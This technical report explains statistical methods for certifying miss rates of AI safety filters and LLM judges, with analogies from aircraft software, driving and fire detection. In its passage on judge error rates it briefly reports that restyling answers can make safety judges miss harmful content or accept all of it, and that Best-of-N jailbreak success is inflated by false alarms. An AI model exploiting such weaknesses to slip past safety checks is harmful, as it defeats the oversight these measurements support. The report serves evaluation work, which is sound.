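Claiming a miss rate of 0.1% requires labellers who overlook fewer than one violation in a thousand, however good the filter is. Labellers can also mark a harmless answer as a violation, which raises the measured miss rate if the filter accepts that answer.

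Engineers who test conventional software make the same assumption about labels. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a protection system that handles 4,602 demands without failure. This supports a failure probability below 0.1% per demand, at 99% confidence, if the test cases are representative and the *oracle*, which decides whether each response was right, is perfect.

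### Certificates from a fitted model

Kezins and colleagues also calculated a probability without counting misses. They fitted a *Gaussian mixture*, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the vectors that each filter computes for 10,000 toxic texts. A filter flags a text when a weighted sum of its vector's entries exceeds a threshold t. Within each component of the mixture, that sum has a normal distribution with a known mean μ and standard deviation σ, so the filter flags a share 1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ) of the component, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The average of these shares, weighted as in the mixture, is the certified share of the mixture that the filter flags.

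| Filter built on | Certified share | Caught in a test of 100 toxic texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100 |
| BERT | 55% | 86 |

The researchers chose these thresholds on the same 100 toxic texts, together with 100 harmless ones, so the right-hand column makes the method look somewhat better than it is. This reuse can't explain the result for Llama. Its threshold coincides with the lowest score among the toxic texts, so the exception for thresholds applies. If 20% of such texts scored below the threshold, the probability that none of the 100 did would be about two in ten billion. More likely, the mixture describes Llama's vectors poorly. Kezins and colleagues fitted it without correlations between a vector's entries, which they list as a limitation of the method.

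A sampled miss rate applies to new texts from the same source, at a stated confidence level, whatever the shape of their distribution. The certified share is exact for points drawn from the fitted mixture, but nothing limits how much the mixture differs from real texts. A low share may still be a useful warning that many toxic texts lie close to the threshold, which is how the researchers interpret BERT's 55%. Neither number applies to kinds of harm absent from the data.

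### Failure rates too low to test

Even with independent cases and perfect labels, the number of test cases needed grows in inverse proportion to the error rate to be demonstrated. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider flight software with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers would wait, on average, more than a million years to see a failure with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

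Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a *prior distribution* over possible failure rates and updates it with the test results. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours with probability t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. For even odds that the system will survive 10⁹ hours, a period that matches a common requirement for aircraft, the observer must first see 10⁹ hours without failure.

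Butler and Finelli's waiting times are less of an obstacle for a text filter, because developers can run it on many texts at once. Butler and Finelli allow that testing is feasible for slow systems that can be run much faster than real time, but add that someone must also determine whether each output is correct. Looking back at their own argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini say that fast computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts about the oracle, the means of judging whether outputs are correct, now matter more. They also say they never set a fixed numerical limit, since what is feasible depends on the system and the evidence. For a filter, the limit comes from labelling, because showing a miss rate below one in a million takes about three million violations and labellers who overlook fewer than one in a million.

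### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor with good reason to trust a system before the test needs less evidence from the test. But a standard Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior distribution, and when failures are rare or absent, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that the assessor has to make up. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a partial belief and takes the worst result over all priors that fit that belief.

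Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. The assessor believes with probability θ that the failure rate X is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and wants to claim that X is no higher than a weaker limit p. After n cases without a failure, their theorem reduces to

P(X ≤ p) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿθ / [(1 − ε)ⁿθ + (1 − p)ⁿ(1 − θ)].

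The worst prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where a test without failures is as likely as it can be while the claim is false.

For a filter with a goal of ε = 0.01% and a claim of p = 0.1%, an assessor who starts with θ = 90% confidence that the filter meets the goal needs 830 violations with none missed to reach 95% confidence in the claim. Starting from 80% takes 1,731 violations, and starting from 50% takes 3,270, more than the 2,995 of the binomial bound. The Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief about this filter, while the binomial 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound.

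If the assessor starts at 90% and is certain that the miss rate is at least 0.001%, one miss raises the number of test violations required from 830 to about 5,400. Without such a lower limit, no amount of testing is enough after a miss, because the worst prior puts the whole 90% on a miss rate of exactly zero, which a single miss refutes. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, emphasise that conservatism is "relative, not absolute", because the worst prior depends on the claim and on the test results. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), when the prior evidence is weak and the tests may not be independent, further successes can eventually reduce a conservative assessor's confidence. A long run without failures may then be better evidence of strong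 dependence between the cases than of a low failure rate.

The method depends on having good reasons for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations, the record of similar systems, and simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. A learned filter usually has no such subsystem, so its developers would have to rely mainly on the record of similar filters. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for this. After n successes in n earlier projects, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). To justify a belief of 90%, the developers would need eight earlier filters from the same process, all with miss rates of at most 0.01%. Showing this for just one of them by testing alone would require about 30,000 violations with none missed.

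Even well-founded 95% confidence that a filter's miss rate is at most 0.1% is hard to use in a calculation for a larger system. It leaves a 5% chance that the miss rate is higher, and in the worst case the filter would then miss every violation. The probability that it misses the next violation could therefore be as high as 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%. Bishop and colleagues, who studied when engineers may treat such a claim as certain, warn that this kind of conservatism can be "very unforgiving". To use 0.1% as the probability of a miss, an assessor could, for example, show with 99.95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.05%.

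## Estimating the true violation rate from an imperfect checker's verdicts

The base rate b, the share of violations among all the answers a system produces, often comes from a learned checker as well. Few developers can pay people to label 100,000 answers, so most run a filter or a language model over the answers and report the share it flags as the violation rate. That share includes false alarms and leaves out missed violations. Developers who know how often the checker makes each mistake can correct for both.

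### Correcting the flagged share

Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests for disease. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the necessary adjustment. It uses the test's *sensitivity*, Se, which is one minus the miss rate, and its *specificity*, Sp, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. A checker flags a share Se of the violations and a share 1 − Sp of the acceptable answers, so the flagged share r is

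r = Se · b + (1 − Sp)(1 − b).

Solving for b gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*:

b = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that flags violations and acceptable answers at the same rate. In the second case, b cannot be estimated from r.

Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% flags 600 of 10,000 answers, or 6%. The estimated true violation rate is 0.03/0.87, or about 3.4%. Roughly 310 of the flagged answers are violations and 290 are false alarms, and the checker missed about 35 more violations.

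If the specificity is 94% instead, the estimate is zero, because false alarms alone would account for all 600 flags. At 93% it is −1.2%, which is impossible, so at least one of the three inputs must be wrong. Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only from 3.4% to 3.9%.

Specificity matters this much because nearly all the answers are acceptable. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model judged whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, with 87.1% sensitivity and 96.8% specificity. At those rates, the formula corrects a flagged share of 5% to 2.1%, but leaves a flagged share of 20% at 20% because misses and false alarms cancel out there.

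An analyst who needs only an upper limit on the violation rate doesn't need to know the specificity. The earlier bound b ≤ P(R)/(1 − m) is r/Se in this notation, or 6.7% in the example. This is almost twice the corrected estimate, but it holds for any false alarm rate.

### Uncertainty in the two error rates

Sensitivity and specificity are estimates from labelled cases. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, describe an East African health study in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The specificity came from a separate study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive, and −1.0% if two had.

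The variance formula has a term for each of the three estimated quantities. With n answers judged by the checker, and a calibration set of n_V violations and n_A acceptable answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ r(1 − r)/n + b² · Se(1 − Se)/n_V + (1 − b)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/n_A ] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Suppose the checker's 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity were measured on 100 violations and 200 acceptable answers. The 95% interval for b then runs from 0.8% to 6.1%. Treating the two rates as exact would give 2.9% to 4.0%, which is far too narrow. Six false alarms among 200 acceptable answers are compatible with a specificity of 94%, and uncertainty about specificity accounts for about 95% of the variance. Running the checker on another million answers would hardly narrow the interval, but labelling 2,000 acceptable answers instead of 200 would narrow it to 2.4–4.5%.

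This simple interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is known to perform poorly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adjust it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Among other changes, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate. For the example with 200 acceptable answers, the adjusted interval is 0% to 5.8%.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the same calculation into a pass-or-fail test of whether a language model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. If the limit is 5%, the example's checker would flag 7.35% of the answers from a system exactly at the limit. To pass, a system's flagged share must be below 7.35% by a margin that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. With 200 acceptable answers in the calibration set, the cutoff is 5.4%, so the system with 6% flagged fails.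 If the calibration uncertainty were ignored, the cutoff would be 6.9% and the system would pass.

Feng and colleagues tried their test on two collections of abusive comments and on SafeRLHF, a collection of language-model answers labelled for safety. The test kept the rate of wrong certifications at the intended 5%. The guarantee is approximate because their theorem allows an extra error that shrinks only as the samples grow. They warn that the normal approximation may be poor when failures are rare, and suggest using exact binomial bounds instead.

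### Prediction-powered inference

The correction can also come directly from the difference between human labels and the checker's verdicts. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that combines many machine predictions with a few true labels and gives valid confidence intervals without assumptions about the machine-learning model.

For example, suppose people label 500 answers drawn at random from the system under test. They find 18 violations (3.6%), while the checker flags 31 answers (6.2%), with 15 false alarms and two misses. The checker thus overstates the violation rate in this sample by 2.6 percentage points. Subtracting 2.6 points from the 6% flagged in the large sample gives an estimate of 3.4%. The analyst doesn't need to estimate the checker's sensitivity or specificity, or assume that they are the same as in any other set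 of cases.

A later version, PPI++, gives the verdicts an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = (violation rate in the labelled sample) + λ · (flagged share in the large sample − flagged share in the labelled sample).

Setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels, and λ = 1 gives the original method. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the machine's predictions are biased. But λ does affect precision. In the example, the best λ is about one half, and λ = 1 is slightly less precise than using the human labels alone because the checker makes almost as many errors (17) as there are violations (18).

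The savings depend on the correlation ρ between verdicts and labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally informative on their own:

N_eff = N_lab / (1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N)),

where N_lab is the number of labelled cases and N the total number. In Arawjo's simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 made each human label worth about 1.5 labels on average. Below 0.2, Arawjo considers the judge too poor to be worth using.

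For a checker with fixed error rates, ρ² falls as violations become rarer. The table shows the results of Arawjo's formula for the example's checker, with 500 of 10,000 answers labeled.

| True violation rate | ρ² | Human labels that 500 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 | about 1,710 |
| 3.4% | 0.45 | about 870 |
| 1% | 0.20 | about 620 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | about 510 |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels needed. If a model produces a violation in one answer out of 1,000, even a checker that is wrong on one answer in 500 is subject to this limit. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

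The intervals are also less reliable when violations are rare. At a violation rate of 0.1%, 500 random answers will usually contain no violation that the checker missed, so the correction accounts only for false alarms. If the labels and verdicts agree completely, the method treats the checker as perfect. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding one invented false positive and one invented false negative to the labelled sample. An exact binomial bound on a larger number of human labels gives better support for a claim that the violation rate is low.

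### Trials with language-model judges

Researchers have tested both methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. They estimate a model's win rate, using a language model as the judge. They hide most of the human votes, compute an interval for the win rate from the judge's verdicts and the remaining votes, and check whether the interval contains the true win rate. They repeat this many times, and the share of intervals that contain the true value is the *coverage*.

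Lee and colleagues applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They calibrated it on a random 10% of the votes and repeated the split 100 times. The 95% intervals contained the true rate 95–99% of the time and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. In a separate simulation, intervals around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate.

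*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair and two judges. It kept 10% of the votes as labels and repeated the split 1,000 times.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | from 0% to nearly 100% | – |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76–96 |
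| PPI++ | close to 90% | 27–30 |

Chen and colleagues also proved that, for large samples, even the original form of prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction whenever the checker is imperfect and the labels are a random sample.

Neither trial shows that the judges reduced the number of human labels needed. Chen and colleagues had 41 to 49 labels per split, which would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide without any judge. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges on Chatbot Arena and found that using the same number of human labels directly would have been more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction with every judge. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to make the correction worthwhile. Win rates are also an easy case because they are usually near 50%, where Lee and colleagues found that a good judge helps most. By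 their criterion, the checker in the worked example would not be worth using at a violation rate of 3.4% if the calibration labels came from a random sample of answers.

Using the raw verdicts is still worse than applying a correction that brings no gain. Arawjo simulated comparisons between systems of equal quality, using judges with various biases. Tests on the raw verdicts often found differences that didn't exist, even when the judge agreed well with people. In one case, Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81, which researchers often call "almost perfect". About 37% of the tests in that case still reported a false difference, instead of the intended 5%. Tests based on prediction-powered inference stayed close to 5%.

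These results assume that the answers to label are chosen at random, so they do not apply if only the answers that the checker flagged are labelled. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each system compared, and separate data for improving the judge's prompt.

### When the checker errs differently on the system under test

The Rogan–Gladen correction lets developers measure a checker's error rates once and reuse them for other systems. It requires the checker to miss the same share of violations, and raise false alarms on the same share of acceptable answers, in the calibration set and in the system under test. The violation rates may differ. If the 500 labelled answers came from an older system with a violation rate of 20%, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would still be about 3.4%. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 would give about 5.6%, because the older system has a different balance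 of misses and false alarms. Lee and colleagues confirmed this difference in a simulation. Prediction-powered inference needs fresh labels from each system, but it works even if the checker's error rates change from one system to the next.

Constant error rates are a strong assumption for language models. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise a safety judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. If the miss rate in the worked example rose from 10% to 34% and the flagged share were still 6%, the true violation rate would be 4.8%, but the correction would still give 3.4%. The paper also found alterations that led some judges to accept every harmful answer. The correction would then give a violation rate of about zero, whatever the true rate.

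The false-alarm rate can change too. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), much of the apparent success of Best-of-N attacks, which try many variations of a prompt until one works, comes from judges' false alarms. A judge with a 3% false-alarm rate has a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers, if its errors are independent. An evaluator who counts any flag as a successful attack would then report success against a system that never produced a violation.

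Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the effect of using one set of judge error rates to compare two models. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. With shared error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. This was worse than the raw verdicts, which put Gemma 13 points behind. Dividing by J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, and a confidence interval for sampling error doesn't account for that mismatch. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and its interval also excluded the true difference.

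Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. This requires labeled outputs from every model, so sharing a correction saves less labeling. An interval that includes zero is not enough to justify sharing. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still indicated a clear gap between two models of almost equal accuracy.

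An impossible estimate can be a sign that the checker's error rates were measured on a different mix of cases, although it can also come from having too few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a specificity based on three labels pushed three of four corrected rates below zero. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) has a much larger audit. Its judge flagged 1,535 of 41,944 pairs of prompts and answers, or 3.7%, as harmful, and the paper compares the judge with two people on 1,050 of the pairs. The counts imply a false-alarm rate of 2.8% if the first person's labels are correct and 7.3% if the second person's are. The second rate cannot apply to the whole collection, because false alarms alone would exceed the 3.7% flagged. The judge flagged 15.5% of the audited pairs, so the audit evidently contained a different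 mix of cases. Even with the first person's labels, an analyst would need to know how the researchers chose the 1,050 pairs before using the audit to correct the 3.7%.

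## Setting the checker's threshold by conformal calibration

A filter usually rejects answers whose harm score reaches a threshold, so developers can choose a miss rate, say 5%, and set the threshold to match. *Conformal calibration* does this using the ranks of the filter's scores for known violations.

### A threshold from ranks

Suppose developers have n known violations that played no part in training the filter. They compute the filter's score for each one and sort the scores from lowest to highest:

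s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ.

They then set the threshold at the k-th smallest score, sₖ, so the filter rejects every answer that scores sₖ or higher.

Now a new violation arrives, exchangeable with the n known ones. Because of exchangeability, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the combined ranking. The filter misses the new violation only if its score is below sₖ, which puts it among the k lowest of the n + 1 scores. Therefore

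P(miss) ≤ k/(n + 1).

The two sides are equal if no two scores are the same, and ties can only make a miss less likely.

For a target of 5% and 99 known violations, the largest k that keeps k/100 within the target is 5. The filter then misses four of the 99 calibration violations, and it misses a new one with probability 5%. With only 18 violations, even a threshold at the lowest score would allow a miss rate of 1/19, or 5.3%, so the developers would have to set k to zero and reject every answer. A useful threshold requires at least 19 known violations for a 5% target, 99 for a 1% target, and 999 for a 0.1% target.

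The argument doesn't depend on how good the score is or how common violations are. Developers can collect violations separately from ordinary traffic, provided the mix of violations is the same as in use. If the mix changes in a known way, weighted conformal methods can correct for it. Developers don't use harmless answers to set the threshold, so they can measure the false-alarm rate on any held-out harmless answers with an ordinary binomial interval.

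Kezins and colleagues set the threshold at the lowest score among 100 toxic texts, which is the case k = 1. A new toxic text from the same source then has at most a 1/101 chance (about 1%) of being missed. The exact binomial bound for the same threshold is 3% because it bounds a different quantity.

### What the 5% averages over

The probability k/(n + 1) covers the random draw of both the calibration violations and the new violation. If many developers each drew 99 violations, set a threshold, and then received one new violation, 5% of the new violations would get through. But a developer whose 99 violations happened to be easy to detect would set the threshold too high, and that filter would miss more than 5% of violations for as long as it was in use.

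*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) describes how much the filter's miss rate varies from one calibration set to another. In this report's notation, and if there are no ties, the miss rate m follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With 99 violations and k = 5, this is Beta(5, 95), with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. The miss rate exceeds 5% for about 44% of calibration sets and 9% for about one in twenty.

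These figures come from a binomial sum. The miss rate exceeds x only if fewer than k of the n calibration scores fall within the lowest-scoring share x of all violations, so

P(m > x) = Σ C(n, i) · xⁱ · (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k − 1.

More data narrows the spread. With 999 violations and k = 50, the mean is still 5%, but the standard deviation falls to 0.7 percentage points.

Whether a guarantee that holds on average is good enough depends on who relies on it. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) study systems that warn of danger, such as another car about to come too close. They argue that an average guarantee serves individual drivers well, since few drivers face more than one collision, but is less reassuring to a company with a large fleet, because failures may be correlated. One reason they might be is that all the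 cars share a threshold. A chatbot's operator is in the same position as the company, because every answer depends on the same filter and the same calibration set.

### A bound for the filter in use

To make a claim about one particular filter, developers can use the same ranks with a smaller k. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, present an "umbrella algorithm" that works with any classifier that produces a score. It follows the Neyman–Pearson approach in statistics, which keeps the more serious kind of error below a limit and then makes the other kind as rare as possible. The algorithm chooses the largest k for which P(m > α) is at most δ. For 99 violations and a limit of 5%, the binomial sum gives:

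| k | Average miss rate | Chance that the filter's miss rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 44% |
| 4 | 4% | 26% |
| 3 | 3% | 12% |
| 2 | 2% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.6% |

At 95% confidence, k has to fall from 5 to 2, so that the filter misses only one of the 99 calibration violations. This agrees with the exact binomial bound, which requires at least 93 violations to show a miss rate below 5% when one is missed.

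With the exact binomial sum, 95% confidence also raises the minimum number of violations to about three times what the average guarantee needs. Even with k = 1, the algorithm needs as many violations as a test without misses, which is 59 instead of 19 for a 5% limit and 299 instead of 99 for a 1% limit. Luo and colleagues describe a much larger difference, writing that the number is proportional to 1/α for an average guarantee and to 1/α² in the standard analysis of a high-confidence guarantee. Their calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which would require about 600 violations for a 5% limit.

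The average guarantee needs a weaker assumption. Tong and colleagues require independent cases. Luo and colleagues point out that moments from the same car journey are not independent of each other, but each can be exchangeable with calibration data from other journeys. The 5% then applies to each moment individually.

Developers who adjust the threshold until the filter misses 5% of their sample get neither guarantee exactly. Tong and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, about half of them from the class to be protected. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate of at most 5%, and cross-validation did no better. With the umbrella algorithm, the rate was at most 5% for at least 95% of the datasets.

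A smaller k lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms. In that simulation, the scores of the two classes were normally distributed, with means two standard deviations apart. With such scores, a threshold that misses 5% of violations rejects 36% of harmless cases, and one that misses 2% rejects 52%.

Real violations may also be scarce. Tong and colleagues applied their method to 6,365 historical observations from a project that forecasts state-led mass killings. Only 60 of the observations preceded a killing. The method uses half of this rare class to train the classifier and the other 30 cases to set the threshold. With 30 cases, it cannot guarantee a miss rate below 7.4% at 90% confidence. They suggested a 20% limit on misses for users who could accept false alarms in up to 40% of the observations that did not precede a killing.

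### Errors that come in degrees

A filter either catches a violation or misses it, but other checkers can be partly right. For example, a model that outlines a tumour on a scan may find most of it. To cover such cases, statisticians define a *loss*, which measures how bad each error is, and limit its expected value, the *risk*.

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) covers models that return a set of possible answers, such as every diagnosis that a scan might support. The loss might be 100 for leaving out a stroke and 0.1 for leaving out "normal". Larger sets leave out less, so they never have a higher loss. For each set size, the method computes an upper confidence bound on the risk, or expected loss. It then picks the smallest size for which the bound is below the limit α at that size and all larger ones. With probability 1 − δ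 over the calibration data, the true risk is then at most α. For losses that are 0 or 1, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound. This bound gives k = 2 for a filter with 99 violations, the same threshold as the umbrella algorithm.

*Conformal risk control* is the corresponding method for averages. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s to limit how often the true answer falls outside the predicted set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend it to any bounded loss that never rises as the setting becomes stricter. Their procedure chooses the least strict setting at which

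(sum of the calibration losses + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss. The extra B allows for the worst that the new case could do. For a filter, B is 1 and the sum is the number of misses, so 99 violations and a 5% target allow four misses, which is k = 5 again. In a test on images of polyps in the gut, the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the model left out, and the target was 10%. Over 1,000 random splits into 1,000 calibration images and 781 test images, the loss averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points.

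Both methods can fail if a stricter setting sometimes raises the loss, as it does when the loss also counts false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed a case in which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the worst possible value. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a repair that replaces the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but helps little with false alarms, because the strictest setting rejects every harmless answer, and so every harmless answer would count as a false alarm at every setting. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead derives the guarantee from the procedure's stability, meaning how little the chosen setting depends on any single case.

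*Learn then Test* (2021) does not need the condition. For each candidate setting, it uses the calibration data to test the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α, and it corrects for the number of tests. With probability 1 − δ, every setting that passes has a risk of at most α.

| Method | What it limits | In what sense | Condition on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold | Miss rate | On average over calibration sets | None needed |
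| Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm | Miss rate | With confidence 1 − δ | None needed |
| Conformal risk control | Expected loss | On average over calibration sets | Never rises as the setting gets stricter |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | Expected loss | With confidence 1 − δ | Never rises as the setting gets stricter |
| Learn then Test | Expected loss | With confidence 1 − δ | None on its direction |

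### Single inputs and groups of inputs

All five methods average over easy and hard violations. A user might prefer a guarantee for each individual text that, if it is a violation, the filter will reject it with probability 95%. No useful method can provide that guarantee without assumptions about the data.

To see why, suppose a second world differs from the real one only in that some harmless text, such as a bread recipe, counts as a violation and makes up a minute share of all violations. In that world, the method has to reject the recipe with a probability of at least 95%. But a calibration set from that world would almost certainly not contain the recipe, so it would look like one from the real world. The method must therefore reject the recipe with nearly the same probability in both worlds. The same reasoning applies to every other harmless text, so the filter would reject about 95%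 of them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) analyses limits of this kind.

Developers can still calibrate by group, which is called *Mondrian conformal prediction*. For example, they can set a separate threshold for each language using only violations in that language, and the bound k/(n + 1) then holds within each language. Luo and colleagues note that calibrating on unsafe cases alone already applies this idea, with "safe" and "unsafe" as the groups.

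Each group needs its own data. For the 13 categories of harm in Llama Guard 4, a 5% target requires at least 247 violations in total for an average guarantee in each category, and 767 for 95% confidence in each category separately. An operator can see which language an answer is in before the filter decides, but not whether it is a case of fraud. The developers could therefore compute a threshold for each category and use the lowest one for all answers. This protects every category but causes more false alarms.

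### Trials with cars, aircraft and fire alarms

Luo and colleagues tested their warning system on recorded driving from nuScenes, which has 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and from a Lyft dataset with about 16,000 scenes. They used one random trajectory from each scene because trajectories within a scene are related. Trajectron++ predicted where nearby vehicles would go, and the score was the predicted distance to the nearest one, weighted by direction. A situation counted as unsafe if the actual distance later fell below a limit.

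The calibration data contained only 50 to 70 unsafe examples for nuScenes and about 50 for Lyft. Over 100 random splits, the average miss rate stayed within the theoretical limit, and false alarms on nuScenes were well below 1%. The proven limit is somewhat looser than k/(n + 1), so a nominal 5% with 50 examples guarantees a miss rate of at most about 7%. Deleting safe examples to make unsafe ones more common in the calibration data hardly changed the results, as expected of a method that uses only the unsafe ones.

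Luo and colleagues consider the variation in miss rate between splits small enough to dispel worries about correlated failures. With a target miss rate of 4% on the Lyft data, the variance was 0.0019, a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. Chance alone would produce about this much variation with 50 calibration examples and a test set of similar size, so it isn't evidence of correlation. But with this much variation, the miss rate measured in a single split could easily be twice the target.

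Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, built a monitor for test pilots, who fly aircraft whose exact handling is still unknown. The monitor is meant to tell the pilot to abort a manoeuvre at least 0.25 seconds before the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. They simulated flights with randomly varied aircraft parameters until 50 had become unsafe. A linear model predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead, and the score compares the predicted state's distance to the nearest unsafe example with its distance to the nearest safe one.

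They repeated the calibration on 10 sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested it on 500 trajectories. Their monitor's average miss rate stayed below the target at every level they tried. One of four alternative scores, the predicted sideways acceleration, slightly exceeded the target, which they attribute to averaging over so few sets. It was also the only alternative to match or beat the learned score at avoiding false alarms, but it uses the formula for the safety limit, so it would not work for a requirement that nobody can write down. The guarantee covers aircraft drawn from the simulated range of parameters, so it holds for a real aircraft only if that aircraft behaves like another such draw.

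Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, studied two publicly available detectors that draw boxes around fire and smoke in camera images and give each box a confidence between 0 and 1. Users often set the alarm threshold at a standard value such as 0.5. At that value, one detector (YOLOv8n) missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other (YOLOv5s) missed 8.4%. Sandireddy split 4,306 labelled images into random halves 200 times, set the threshold at the k-th smallest score in one half, and measured the errors in the other. For a 5% target, the typical threshold was 0.277 for the first detector and 0.420 for the second. These are the results when the score is the highest confidence of any box:

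| Target | YOLOv8n: misses | YOLOv8n: false alarms | YOLOv5s: misses | YOLOv5s: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 1.3% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 6.9% |

The averages meet every target, although individual splits varied by about one percentage point and some exceeded the target. At the 5% target, the detectors caught more than 99% of images with both fire and smoke, but only 91.8% and 91.4% of those with smoke alone, so the easier images offset the harder ones in the average. This is a serious weakness in an early-warning system, because faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire.

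Some images with a distant fire or thin smoke scored zero because the detector drew no box. If more than 1% of fires scored zero, meeting a 1% target would require sounding the alarm for every image. This explains why one of Sandireddy's other scoring rules, which ignored very small boxes, had false-alarm rates of 19% and 22% at that target.

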